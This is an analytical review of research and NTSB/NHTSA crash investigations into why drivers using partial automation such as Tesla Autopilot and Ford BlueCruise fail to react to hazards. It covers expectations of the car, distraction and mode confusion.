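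The participants' own accounts suggest a different explanation. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite what the researchers had told them. After the event, each participant rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. All 21 drivers who crashed gave high ratings, as did 25 who avoided the object. The 26 drivers who gave low ratings all avoided it. Drivers in the high-trust and low-trust groups showed visible surprise at almost the same time, about seven and a half seconds before the object. But the typical low-trust driver steered 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.10 seconds before. Both groups seem to have noticed something at the same point but differed in whether they thought they or the car needed to deal with it.

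These ratings need some caution because participants gave them after hitting or missing the object. Someone who has just driven into an inflatable car without braking has an obvious reason to say he thought his own car would stop. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that they can show only an association. Participants also knew they were in a study with researchers in the back seat, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything solid.

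Still, the explanation fits a silent-failure experiment with adaptive cruise control that Pipkorn and colleagues describe. When the car ahead braked and the system did nothing, its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. As a driver approaches an object, it appears to grow, slowly at first and then very fast. Drivers who expect their own car to brake seem to let the object grow larger before they step in. Waiting works every time the car does brake, so drivers with good automation get practice in waiting too long.

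The older account, in which people stop checking a reliable machine, still explains some of the Swedish crashes. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour. Just before the crest, they were looking ahead about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for those who avoided the object. Paying less attention earlier in the drive may have made them slower to understand what they were looking at.

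Louw (2016) also separated looking from understanding. The experiment put 75 drivers in simulated Level 2 automation and interfered with their view of the road, using fog on the screen or an extra task. When told to attend to a developing event, the groups first looked at different places, but these differences disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how often they crashed. If looking back at the road were enough to avoid a crash, the drivers with a clear view from the start should have had some advantage.

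Drivers may wait to react to a hazard even when they know that the car will not respond to it. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, told 48 people that their simulated car could not detect or respond to any hazard. When driving manually, most of them reacted to a pedestrian or an oncoming car before it became dangerous, but with the automation on, they tended to react afterwards. This may be partly because the researchers had asked them to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, which gave them a reason not to brake until they had to. Owners who enjoy using their system may be similarly reluctant to brake on the road.

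Victor and colleagues' experiments had no group who drove manually, so they cannot show how many people would have hit the object without automation. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza partly addressed this by repeating the inflatable-car scenario with 48 Volvo employees. Fifteen used adaptive cruise control and steered the car themselves. The other 33 had automation they did not have to supervise, so they could read or use their phones. It issued a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the object.

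None of the 33 drivers crashed. When the request came, 17 were looking at a phone, a tablet or something else unrelated to driving. They took an average of 2.7 seconds to put a hand on the wheel and between four and five seconds to switch off the automation, so most had taken control before the lead car moved aside. These drivers, who had been free to ignore the road but received a warning, did better than those who had supervised for half an hour and received none.

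The 15 drivers with adaptive cruise control had no warning, but all avoided the object too. If their true risk had been 28%, as in the earlier experiments, the chance of all 15 avoiding it would have been less than 1 in 100. The participants and instructions were different, so automatic steering may not explain the whole gap. But the result agrees with Strand and colleagues' finding that people recover worse when the car steers as well.

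### NHTSA's frontal collisions

The test-track result came after the Williston crash, so it does not count as anticipation. But if drivers see hazards and wait for the car to respond, crash records should include collisions in which the hazard was visible for a long time and the driver did nothing until the last moment. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, includes many such collisions.

NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and judged 467 of them relevant when it closed the case in April 2024, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). In 211 of the relevant crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, a person or an obstacle in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In the other 256, the Tesla left the road, 145 times on a slippery surface and 111 times after the driver seemed to have cancelled the automated steering without realising it.

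Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal collisions, all of which happened between January 2018 and August 2022. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 of them, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42 and less than two seconds in eight. An attentive driver would have had the hazard in view for five seconds or more in 59 of these crashes, or just over half.

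A car at 70 mph covers 31.3 metres a second. Hard braking on a dry road slows it at about 0.8 g, or 7.85 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance, the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, is about 62 metres. The car covers that distance in two seconds at 70 mph, so to stop short of a stationary hazard, the driver has to start braking at least two seconds before he would reach it at that speed. He has about eight seconds to start braking if the hazard is visible for ten seconds, three if it is visible for five, and almost none if it is visible for two.

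Three seconds is enough for a driver who is watching the road. It is tight for someone who has to put down a phone first, since Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to react, even with a warning in most cases. The 19 crashes in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more are much harder to explain as slow reactions, because a driver could have taken twice the average time and still stopped.

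These figures slightly overstate the drivers' chances, because NHTSA measured from the moment the hazard would have entered an engaged driver's view, and a distant car may be visible for some time before anyone can tell that it isn't moving. But braking helps even if the driver can't stop in time. If the driver at 70 mph begins braking when only 31 metres remain, he will hit the obstacle at about 49 mph, with half the energy. NHTSA could therefore describe the 211 crashes as ones that an attentive driver had time to avoid or at least make less severe, although in eight of those it timed, the hazard was visible for less than two seconds.

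NHTSA also had data on what drivers did before 135 of the crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. NHTSA did not publish the overlap, but at least 60% of drivers must have neither braked nor steered before the last second. They had nevertheless met Autopilot's requirements at the time for showing that they were engaged.

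The 82% figure excludes drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash, so it doesn't measure how often people supervising Autopilot fail to brake for a stopped vehicle. Drivers who brake late may also be missing, because they may hit the obstacle too gently for the crash to be reported. Tesla received automatic crash reports mainly when an airbag or a similar device had fired, which NHTSA estimates happens in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Collisions in which nobody braked are therefore probably over-represented.

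A fairer comparison is with the people who crashed on the test track. None of the 21 braked, and about half never steered. In NHTSA's cases, the large majority of drivers braked or steered very late or not at all. The two groups look similar, though their speeds differed and the obstacles were very different. But when a vehicle log shows no braking, we can't tell from it whether the driver watched a truck and waited or never looked up. The test-track results show that drivers can watch and wait, but they don't show how common this was among the 135.

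The same uncertainty applies to individual crashes in the investigation. In July 2023 a Tesla on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The crash was fatal and very similar to the one at Williston. After inspecting the car and the scene, NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. This shows that the driver was not attentive enough, but not what the driver was doing instead.

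### Culver City and Delray Beach

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes a crash in Culver City, California, that closely resembles the test-track scenario. On the morning of January 22, 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 with Autopilot on. A fire truck was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle ahead moved right to go around the truck. With no vehicle in front of it, the Tesla accelerated and hit the fire truck at 31 mph. The driver reported no injuries.

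According to Automotive Report's *NTSB: Autopilot flaw, driver inattention caused Tesla crash*, the lane change revealed the fire truck three to four seconds before the crash. A car braking at 0.8 g from 31 mph stops in about 12 metres, which it would cover in just under a second without braking. The driver therefore had roughly two to three seconds to begin braking. In the experiments where drivers had three or four seconds and usually a warning, the average takeover time was between one and two seconds, so most of those drivers could probably have stopped in time.

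The Tesla sounded a collision warning only 0.49 seconds before impact, about seven metres from the truck, which was too late for even instant braking to stop it. The emergency braking did not activate. The car detected no hands on the wheel, and the driver neither steered nor braked, according to Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019).

A witness in another car told police and the NTSB that the driver was looking down at what appeared to be an electronic device, according to Carrier Management. If the witness was right, the driver probably never saw the fire truck, and the Swedish experiments explain little about his crash beyond the difficulty of the situation. Without the witness, it would be much less clear from the vehicle data whether he was looking away or watching the road and waiting for the car to act.

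The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and over-reliance, as well as Autopilot's design. Tesla replied, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), that its own data showed that people using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. Even if that is right, drivers could be very bad at catching the rare hazards that Autopilot misses.

The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, fits the older laboratory research least well. Just after six in the morning on March 1, 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm's private driveway without stopping and began to cross a highway. A Tesla Model 3 struck the side of its trailer and passed underneath, losing its roof. The Tesla's 50-year-old driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* records that the car coasted for about 1,680 feet (510 metres) after the impact.

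He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the impact. A little under eight seconds before the impact, the car stopped detecting his hands on the wheel, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*. So within two or three seconds of turning the system on, he had either let go of the wheel or was holding it too lightly for the car to detect.

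The decline in vigilance took about 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 flight simulation, and Mackworth's limit was half an hour. The Williston driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, so fading attention is at least plausible in that crash. The Delray Beach driver had used it for only ten seconds, too short a time for automated driving to have caused his vigilance to fade, although he could have been tired or distracted before he switched the system on.

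If Autopilot had always coped with that kind of road on earlier trips, the driver might have expected it to cope again and stopped watching the road as soon as he engaged it. He might also have engaged it because he wanted to do something else. In that case, he decided to stop watching before the automation was on, and experiments that switch the automation on for participants and then wait for their attention to decline would not capture that decision.

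The NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to yield first among the causes and attributed the Tesla driver's inattention to over-reliance. Its case for over-reliance is weaker here than at Williston, at least based on the driver's behaviour during the trip. Eight seconds without hands detected on the wheel is little evidence of a habit, and a driver steering for himself might also have expected the truck to stop. The crash is stronger evidence against declining vigilance as an explanation than it is for any of the other explanations.

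### How recoverable drivers looked

Studies that used takeover requests made drivers seem better able to recover than the drivers in these crashes. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with a takeover request, and only 62 concerned Level 2. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested under more than one condition, so many participants had practice, and they reacted about a second faster the second time. Because the averages also leave out people who never responded, they describe alert people reacting to a signal they half expected.

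However, the researchers were mostly not studying partial automation. At Level 3, a car that reaches its limits is supposed to request a takeover, and engineers need to know how long people take to respond. It is a mistake to apply those times to a Level 2 driver who gets no request. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar warning that their averages could not support conclusions about the likelihood of a crash, since crashes may come from extremely slow responses that an average does not show.

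All but 13 of the 129 reassuring studies appeared in 2015 or later. By then, Nilsson, Stanton and others had shown drivers failing to recover from unannounced failures of adaptive cruise control, and Strand and colleagues had found that automatic steering made the problem worse. There was less of this earlier research, but it was closer to what happened on the road. In 2021 Pipkorn and colleagues wrote that most evidence on critical situations still came from studies of automation that warns the driver, and in 2026 Lee and colleagues made much the same criticism.

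Most people can probably recover if a warning comes early enough, as the takeover studies concluded. But a car can warn its driver only about a hazard it has detected, and these cars usually crashed because they had not detected the hazard in time. The Tesla at Williston never identified the truck. The one at Culver City identified the fire truck about half a second before hitting it, so the driver's ability to respond to a takeover request hardly mattered.

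## Phones, screens and other tasks taken up while the car drives

In the 1993 flight simulation, people monitored the automation badly only when they had other work to do, so how well drivers monitor a car's automation probably depends a good deal on whether they take up other tasks. A few experiments tested whether they do before Autopilot went on sale, and the phones and screens in several later crashes give some indication of which tasks owners chose.

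### What drivers did when the choice was theirs

In many experiments, the researchers assign the distraction. *Highly automated driving, secondary task performance and driver state* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2012) found that people in a simulator handled incidents about as well under automation as in manual driving, unless they were busy with an assigned side task at the time. Louw, Merat and Jamson, in *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, had people read while the car drove itself, then take over and change lanes to avoid a stationary vehicle. Experiments like these measure how well distracted people recover, but they can't show how many would have taken up a distraction on their own.

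In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) had 49 people drive the same 55 miles of simulated motorway three times at the University of Leeds. Nearly all were men, and most had decades of driving experience. They controlled both speed and steering on the first drive. On the second, the car controlled speed for 25 of them and steering for the other 24. On the third, it controlled both. The drivers could watch a DVD, read a magazine, do a puzzle, eat or put on make-up whenever they felt comfortable.

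In the group that began with automatic speed control, a DVD was running for 3.5% of the manual drive, 4.0% of the second drive and 23.1% of the third. In the group that began with automatic steering, the figures were 1.6%, 18.0% and 43.7%. The increase from the first drive to the third was statistically significant in both groups. The difference between the groups came fairly close to significance but did not reach it. The steering group also had three instances of eating on the manual drive, 22 on the second and 33 on the third. Even the 24 people who never switched on a DVD looked at the centre of the road less as the car did more of the driving.

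Carsten and colleagues suggested why automatic steering might matter more than automatic speed control. A driver who steers has to keep watching the road ahead, because a small error in direction soon takes the car out of its lane. On a quiet motorway, someone who controls only the speed can check now and then that nothing is close in front. Automating the steering therefore removes a task that kept the driver's eyes on the road.

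The researchers asked participants to take as much care as they would on a real road, but also told them that the automation was 100% reliable, which made watching a film fairly sensible. Some people may have taken the offer of a DVD as a hint to watch it. Everyone had also driven the same road twice before getting full automation, so boredom may explain part of the increase. Car owners, by contrast, have manual instructions to watch the road, and a real crash would hurt them. Someone reading the Leeds results in 2012 could reasonably have expected owners to be more careful than the participants.

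Carsten and colleagues thought designers might not be able to keep insisting that the driver was responsible for everything. They pointed out that drivers might feel justified in taking up other tasks, since the automation would otherwise give them little besides less effort.

In *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions* (Jamson, Merat and colleagues, 2013), drivers could also choose whether to take up a side task. They again spent more time on entertainment and less on watching the road when the car drove itself. However, they looked at the road more in heavy traffic, so they seem to have adjusted their attention to how much supervision they thought the car needed. This is partly reassuring, but on an almost empty highway at night, the traffic gives drivers no reason to look up, and a stopped car can be especially dangerous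 because they don't expect it.

The same year, Llaneras, Salinger and Green reported a test-track comparison of adaptive cruise control with a system that also steered. They concluded that drivers using a basic but reliable steering system would probably do side tasks more often and choose riskier ones that kept their eyes off the road for longer. Because the finding concerns which tasks drivers took up and how often, they must have chosen at least some of them. The conclusion applied to a system that did not monitor or restrict its driver. Autopilot was fairly close to this at its release, since it checked only for force on the steering wheel and could go for minutes without an alert.

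Studies on public roads later supported these results. The NTSB cites Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021), who found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were both longer with partial automation on than in manual driving. Other road studies the board cites, by Reagan and colleagues, found that drivers handled phones and in-car devices more. In road studies, however, drivers decide when to switch the automation on, and they may do so on easy stretches where they would have looked away more often anyway. This can't explain the Leeds results, because those drivers used the same road every time.

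The experiments of 2012 and 2013 therefore led to a fairly specific prediction that could have been wrong. When the car both steered and controlled its speed, many drivers looked at something else, although they could have used their spare attention to watch the road.

### The last 30 seconds in San Antonio

The San Antonio crash of February 2024 left a detailed record of where the driver was looking. His Ford was traveling at a steady 75 mph, or about 110 feet a second. The distances in the table are calculated from that speed, and the other details come from the NTSB.

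| Seconds before impact | Distance to the stopped Honda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | about 3,200 feet | Sound and message tell the driver to look at the road |
| 12 | 1,300 feet | Honda comes into clear view |
| 8 | 880 feet | Second alert to look at the road |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 550 to 390 feet | Driver looks at the centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 390 to 350 feet | Looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 350 to 175 feet | Looks at the screen |
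| 1.6 to 1.2 | 175 to 130 feet | Looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 130 to 20 feet | Looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 20 feet to impact | Looks at the road |

Each alert meant that the driver had been looking away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. He was therefore already looking away when the Honda came into view, and he missed about the first four of the 12 seconds in which he could have seen it. Between the second alert and the start of the detailed record, he could have looked at the road for three seconds at most. In all, he looked at the road for one to four of those 12 seconds. The NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

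The board's report is inconsistent about how long the driver looked at the road in the final five seconds. Its analysis lists forward glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of one second, but its factual section gives the total as no more than 0.4 seconds. One second is probably right, because the listed glances at the road and the screen add up to exactly five seconds, and 0.4 seconds may have been meant as the longest single glance. The camera system recorded the driver's gaze only five times a second, so a glance listed as 0.2 seconds is a single reading.

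Throughout these five seconds, the same camera system rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Its timer restarted whenever he looked through the windshield, even for 0.2 seconds, so a driver could in principle look away for 4.8 of every five seconds without setting off an alert. Each of this driver's last three looks at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the longest single glance that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for in-car displays. But together they left him almost no time to understand what was in front of him.

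The NTSB compares the San Antonio driver's glances with those in the Horrey and Wickens simulator study. He needed to start braking hard, at 0.8 g, about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of the Honda. His first recorded look at the road in the final five seconds began 3.6 seconds before impact. If he had kept looking and responded in 1.5 seconds, the simulator average after short glances at a display, he would have just managed to stop. If he had taken 2 seconds, the average after long glances, he would have hit the Honda at about 37 mph instead of 75.

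The simulator results can explain a late response, but this driver did not respond at all. Horrey and Wickens did not test the effect of glancing at the road for 0.4 seconds and then returning to the screen. Their hazards also moved into the driver's path, whereas the Honda was stopped in its lane. At night, a stopped car and a moving one can look much alike from a distance.

The main sign that a car ahead has stopped is that it appears to grow quickly. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so the Honda would have appeared to grow by about 12% during the driver's first 0.4-second look and by about a third during his second. He could easily have missed the first change, especially with little traffic and no reason to expect a stopped car. The second should have been much more obvious, but by then he had only 1.6 seconds left. He told police that he "saw a black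 thing, and that's about all."

According to Ford's notes of a conversation two weeks later, the driver said he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed this, since he had been looking up every second or two. People who glance at the road this often could feel they are supervising the car while taking in very little.

People look at navigation screens in any car, but the best argument that BlueCruise contributed to the crash is how little the driver looked back at the road. If he had been steering by hand at 75 mph, looking at the road for only one second in every five would probably have let the car drift, and the drift would have made him look up for longer. This fits Carsten and colleagues' account of steering well. With lane-keeping automated, he could look at the screen most of the time and the car would still seem under control.

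Other explanations remain possible. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, but in the only image the camera saved, taken two seconds before impact, the driver's left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open. His first phone showed no calls or outgoing texts in the three hours before the crash, but the board could not obtain the records of a second phone he carried.

### Mountain View and a fault the driver knew about

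The crash at Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018, is hard to explain by the driver not knowing what his car couldn't do, which is a common explanation for over-reliance. A 38-year-old software engineer was commuting to work on US Highway 101 in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. The car steered into the gore, the wedge of pavement between the through lanes and a left exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, killing him. An earlier crash had crushed the device meant to cushion such an impact, and the NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

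Autopilot had been on for the last 19 minutes. About 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before the barrier, it began steering left. Two seconds later, the car was in the middle of the gore and no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The car detected no hands on the wheel and gave no warning, and the driver did not brake or steer.

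A strategy game was open on his phone at the time. During the last 11.5 minutes, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, compared with less than one kilobyte a minute overnight while he slept. The higher rate was almost exactly what the NTSB estimates for an online game. The NTSB could not tell from the logs whether he was holding the phone, but concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

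Phone logs show that the game was also active during his commute on every weekday that week, and the car's data show that Autopilot was on at those times. His wife told investigators that he loved playing games on his phone but never did so while driving. She may not have known, or he may not have thought of it as driving when Autopilot was on. The logs don't show whether he also played on trips when he was steering.

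He knew that Autopilot had trouble at this interchange. His family and a friend said that it had steered him towards the gore many times. The car's data show two similar incidents, on February 27 and March 19, apparently at the same place. Both times, Autopilot steered left and he steered back to the right within two seconds, with his hands detected on the wheel. After the second incident, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning." Four days later, Autopilot steered left again and he did not correct it.

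According to his phone logs, he had the game open during his commute on March 19, the morning of the near miss, and again on each of the next four mornings. He apparently did not see the near miss as a reason to stop playing on the way to work.

He was also well informed about Autopilot in general. He had owned the car for about four months, watched videos about the system and belonged to an online group for owners. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features, and his wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the car or the road as a factor.

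One explanation is that he knew the car might fail there but did not notice he had reached that spot. He could have planned to put the phone down before the interchange and lost track of how far he had driven. If so, his trust in Autopilot may have been quite accurate, but he overestimated his ability to keep track of the road while playing a game.

He had caught the error at least twice, quickly and without harm, which may also have made him more confident that he would always catch it. Investigators found only two earlier incidents in the 15 days of data they examined, so on most mornings either the car passed the gore safely or he was steering at that point. Each safe trip could have made the danger seem smaller, even though he knew about the fault.

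Laboratory work on trust had found something similar 25 years earlier. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Trust in the automation fell when a fault appeared, then gradually recovered as people learned to work around the fault, even when it continued. Lee and Moray argued that people choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the machine against their confidence in doing the job themselves.

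A driver who keeps using Autopilot after a near miss fits these findings. If he can predict where it goes wrong, it is sensible to keep using it everywhere else, as long as he does take over in those places. Running the simulated plant was the operators' only job, so they had every reason to keep watching the faulty equipment. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that someone would learn about a fault, work around it successfully and then miss it because he was playing a game.

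Ignorance of a system's limits can still matter. In the Swedish test-track experiments, nearly all of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, and the Williston driver may never have learned that Autopilot could miss a crossing truck. But better information would not have helped the Mountain View driver much, because he already knew the most relevant fact. A driver whose trust is calibrated, in Lee and See's sense, can know when he needs to watch the road and still fail to watch it.

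### Philadelphia: alcohol, a phone and 72 mph

The Philadelphia crash, eight days after the one in San Antonio, involved the same model of car in the same hands-free mode. At 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old driver going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit a stationary Hyundai in a work zone on Interstate 95 and pushed it into a disabled Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota had got out or were getting out, and both died.

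Several things could explain why she did not react. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but could not show when she had last used cannabis. She also seems to have been holding a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they do not rule out the use of an app.

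Her speed reduced the time she had to react. The board calculated from the curve of the road that the Hyundai would have been visible for at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at her speed of 72 mph and 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph speed limit. Braking at 0.8 g, she would have needed to start about two seconds before impact to stop from 72 mph, and 1.3 seconds before to stop from 45 mph. She therefore had about three seconds to decide, and would have had more than six and a half at the speed limit.

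She may have had less time than this. If the car ahead of her swerved late around the stopped vehicles, it could have hidden the Hyundai until she was too close to stop. The board still thought an attentive driver at the posted speed would probably have had time to at least begin an avoidance manoeuvre.

Automation is one of several possible causes, and alcohol alone might have been enough. About 30% of US road deaths occur in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and most of those drivers are not using automation. The driver had switched to hands-free mode only 86 seconds before the crash, which gives little support to the idea that supervising the car had gradually worn down her attention. The car's log also recorded her eyes as off the road about ten seconds before BlueCruise came on, at 77 mph, though she might have been looking down to switch it on.

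The best evidence of over-reliance is the way the driver seems to have held her phone. She received an alert to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. By the last five seconds, she was apparently holding the phone at the top of the steering wheel, in the monitoring camera's blind spot. The NTSB inferred that she was using the phone in a way that avoided alerts, which would mean she had worked out how to look away from the road without triggering them. But the top of the wheel is also a convenient place to rest a phone, and the NTSB could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise.

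The NTSB's summary of the crash lists alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably from a phone. It attributes the distraction to "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. The driver's speed also contributed, as did Ford's failure to make the system limit it. Ordinary experiments on trust did not test this combination. In the Leeds study, for example, the researchers set the automation's speed at the legal limit and told participants to drive with due care. Researchers measuring the effect of automation have good reason to exclude drink and speeding, which would make that effect harder to see.

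The Philadelphia crash is therefore a weak test of the laboratory research. But it exposes an assumption in most of that research, that the person supervising the car is sober and trying to do the job. If people who have been drinking are more willing to drive because they expect the car to help, automation could change who is on the road as well as how they behave. One crash cannot show whether this happens, and the NTSB did not find that it had happened here.

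### Drifting off and deciding to look away

The NTSB gives the Mountain View crash as its clear example of intentional misuse, as opposed to the unintentional mind-wandering that happens when too little holds a driver's attention. In its earlier Level 2 investigations, it mostly inferred disengagement from drivers' failure to react to obvious hazards, which can't show whether they meant to stop watching.

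Only some crashes fit easily into either the intentional or the unintentional form. The Mountain View driver surely meant to play the game, but he can't have meant to miss the interchange. In San Antonio, each look at the map was deliberate and had a reasonable purpose, but the driver may not have noticed how little he was watching the road. The board's findings of probable cause partly reflect this difference. They included misuse for Philadelphia, but named only over-reliance and disengagement for San Antonio. A driver may often pick up the phone intentionally and then look at it for longer than planned.

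The distinction still matters because the two forms call for different remedies. An alert can help a driver whose mind has wandered, since he presumably wants to watch the road, but a driver who wants to use his phone may treat it as a nuisance and do just enough to make it stop. Explaining the system's limits will do little for either driver if he already understands them.

The older laboratory research mainly predicted unintentional disengagement. Mackworth's observers became less vigilant without meaning to, and participants in the 1993 flight simulation missed failures while doing assigned tasks. Neither result gave much reason to expect that a driver would choose to play a game on the way to work. Bainbridge's example of operators who kept logs inattentively was closer, but those operators were not seeking entertainment.

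The simulator studies of 2012 and 2013 anticipated that drivers would choose to do other things. Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the woman supervising the car had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. The car used a developmental system that the public could not buy, but her behaviour was close to what Carsten and colleagues had recorded in Leeds six years earlier, when drivers with full automation had a DVD on for a quarter to almost half of the trip.

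The Leeds participants had permission to watch the DVD, and the researchers had told them that the automation would not fail, so they were not misusing it. The experiment showed that people like to be entertained when a car is driving itself, which is a necessary part of the explanation for intentional misuse. It did not test whether they would still watch after repeated warnings, or after the car had nearly hit a barrier with them inside. The researchers were better at predicting that drivers would be tempted than at predicting how little some would do to resist.

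Drivers also use phones in cars without automation. A national survey in 2018 estimated that 9.7% of US drivers were using a phone, handheld or hands-free, at a typical moment in daylight. A study of more than 3,000 drivers found that the risk of a crash was about 3.6 times as high when they were interacting with a handheld phone. Phone use before a Tesla or Ford crash is therefore not enough to show that automation led the driver to pick up the phone. Stronger evidence comes from simulator and public-road studies, in which people took up side tasks more when the car was doing the driving. Those comparisons support a general effect, but they can't establish whether the Mountain View driver would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car.

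## Mode confusion: believing the car is still steering or braking

If the automatic steering switches off without the driver noticing, the car can run off even an empty road within seconds. When the steering is still on, the main danger of looking at a phone is that something may appear in the road. NHTSA counted 111 Tesla crashes that appear to have happened because the driver didn't notice the steering had switched off. Psychologists had described the underlying error among airline pilots about 20 years before Autopilot went on sale.

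### From cockpits to cars

Someone who types a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on has made a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, defines it as doing what would suit one mode of a device when the device is in another. The chapter attributes the error to both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device on which the same action has different effects in different modes.

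Sarter and Woods (1993) studied mode confusion in "glass cockpits", where computer screens had replaced many older instruments. Their report for NASA covered pilots' experiences with the flight management system, a computer that can guide an aircraft along a planned route, and an experiment on how well pilots understood it. It also included an early version of their 1995 paper on mode error. They argued that designers had kept adding modes without helping pilots keep track of them, and that more capable and independent systems had created new kinds of mode error.

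On a simple machine, the mode changes only when the operator changes it, so an operator who remembers the last command knows the mode. An autopilot can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. The pilot therefore can't rely on memory and has to keep checking the display. Pilots complained that they could miss a change unless they stared at it.

In a car with partial automation, speed control and steering are separate functions, so one can be on while the other is off. Suppose a driver presses on the wheel a little too hard and switches off the automatic steering. A symbol on the instrument panel changes, but he is looking at the road or his phone. He then relaxes his grip, which would have been safe a moment earlier. For a second or two the car continues more or less straight, so its movement gives him no sign that the steering is off.

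Adaptive cruise control on its own offers fewer chances for this kind of error. A driver might cancel it by touching the brake, forget, and expect the car to slow for the traffic ahead. But he would still be steering, so he would probably be watching the road, and the car would lose speed with his foot off the pedals. With automatic steering added, the car can hold its speed while neither the driver nor the car is steering, which for a moment feels the same as having both systems on.

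The simulator experiments by Nilsson, Stanton, Strand and their colleagues did not test mode confusion, because their drivers could misjudge whether the car would act but had no reason to be wrong about whether the automation was on. Before 2016, the case for expecting mode confusion in partially automated cars rested largely on aviation, and the same was true of Stanton and Marsden's worries about over-reliance.

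### Road studies after Autopilot's release

Researchers began to record mode confusion in partially automated cars soon after people could buy them. Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of what is happening around them, kept notes while driving a Tesla Model S for six months. In a 2017 paper based on those notes, she reported mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes, among other problems. One driver's notes can't show how common these problems are, and an expert is more likely than most people to notice them. But her experience suggests that knowing about mode confusion does not prevent it.

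Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, analysed video of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, England. The drivers were aged 20 to 49, and all had used features such as adaptive cruise control before. The researchers explained Autopilot's controls and displays, including how to override it, and reminded the drivers that they were responsible for the car. A safety driver sat beside each participant, and four cameras recorded the road, the controls, the instrument panel and the cabin.

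In about eight hours of driving, the researchers counted five cases of mode confusion, involving four of the 12 drivers. In every case the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off. Some had never engaged it properly, some had misread the display, and some had unknowingly switched it off by pressing on the wheel.

One driver, wanting to see whether Autopilot would take an exit, signalled, asked "will it do it?" and kept both hands hovering near the wheel. A small steering input then cancelled Autopilot, but the driver's hands stayed off the wheel. When the car did not take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." The driver had been alert, watching the road and ready to act, but still did not realize that Autopilot had been off.

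Another driver tried to switch Autopilot on with the control stalk and let go of the wheel. Autopilot had not engaged, but the driver corrected the mistake quickly because the instrument panel showed that it was off. In a third case, Autopilot was on and the driver, who was watching the scene outside, missed a message to hold the wheel until a tone sounded 15 seconds later. The driver seemed confused by the tone and put both hands back on the wheel only after the safety driver explained it.

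A driver who has handed over the steering may watch the road more, but then looks at the instrument panel less and is more likely to miss a change of mode, which Banks and colleagues see as a paradox. Looking at the panel may not be enough. FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) describes research in which drivers did not always understand important information on such systems' displays.

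The five cases cannot give a reliable rate for ordinary driving. The videos came from an experiment on how people hand over and take back control, so the researchers prompted drivers to do both more often than they might have on a commute. Each change of control gave drivers another chance to make a mistake, and none had time to get used to the car. On the other hand, the researchers defined mode confusion as a driver saying that the system was in the wrong mode, so they could have missed drivers who were confused but didn't say so.

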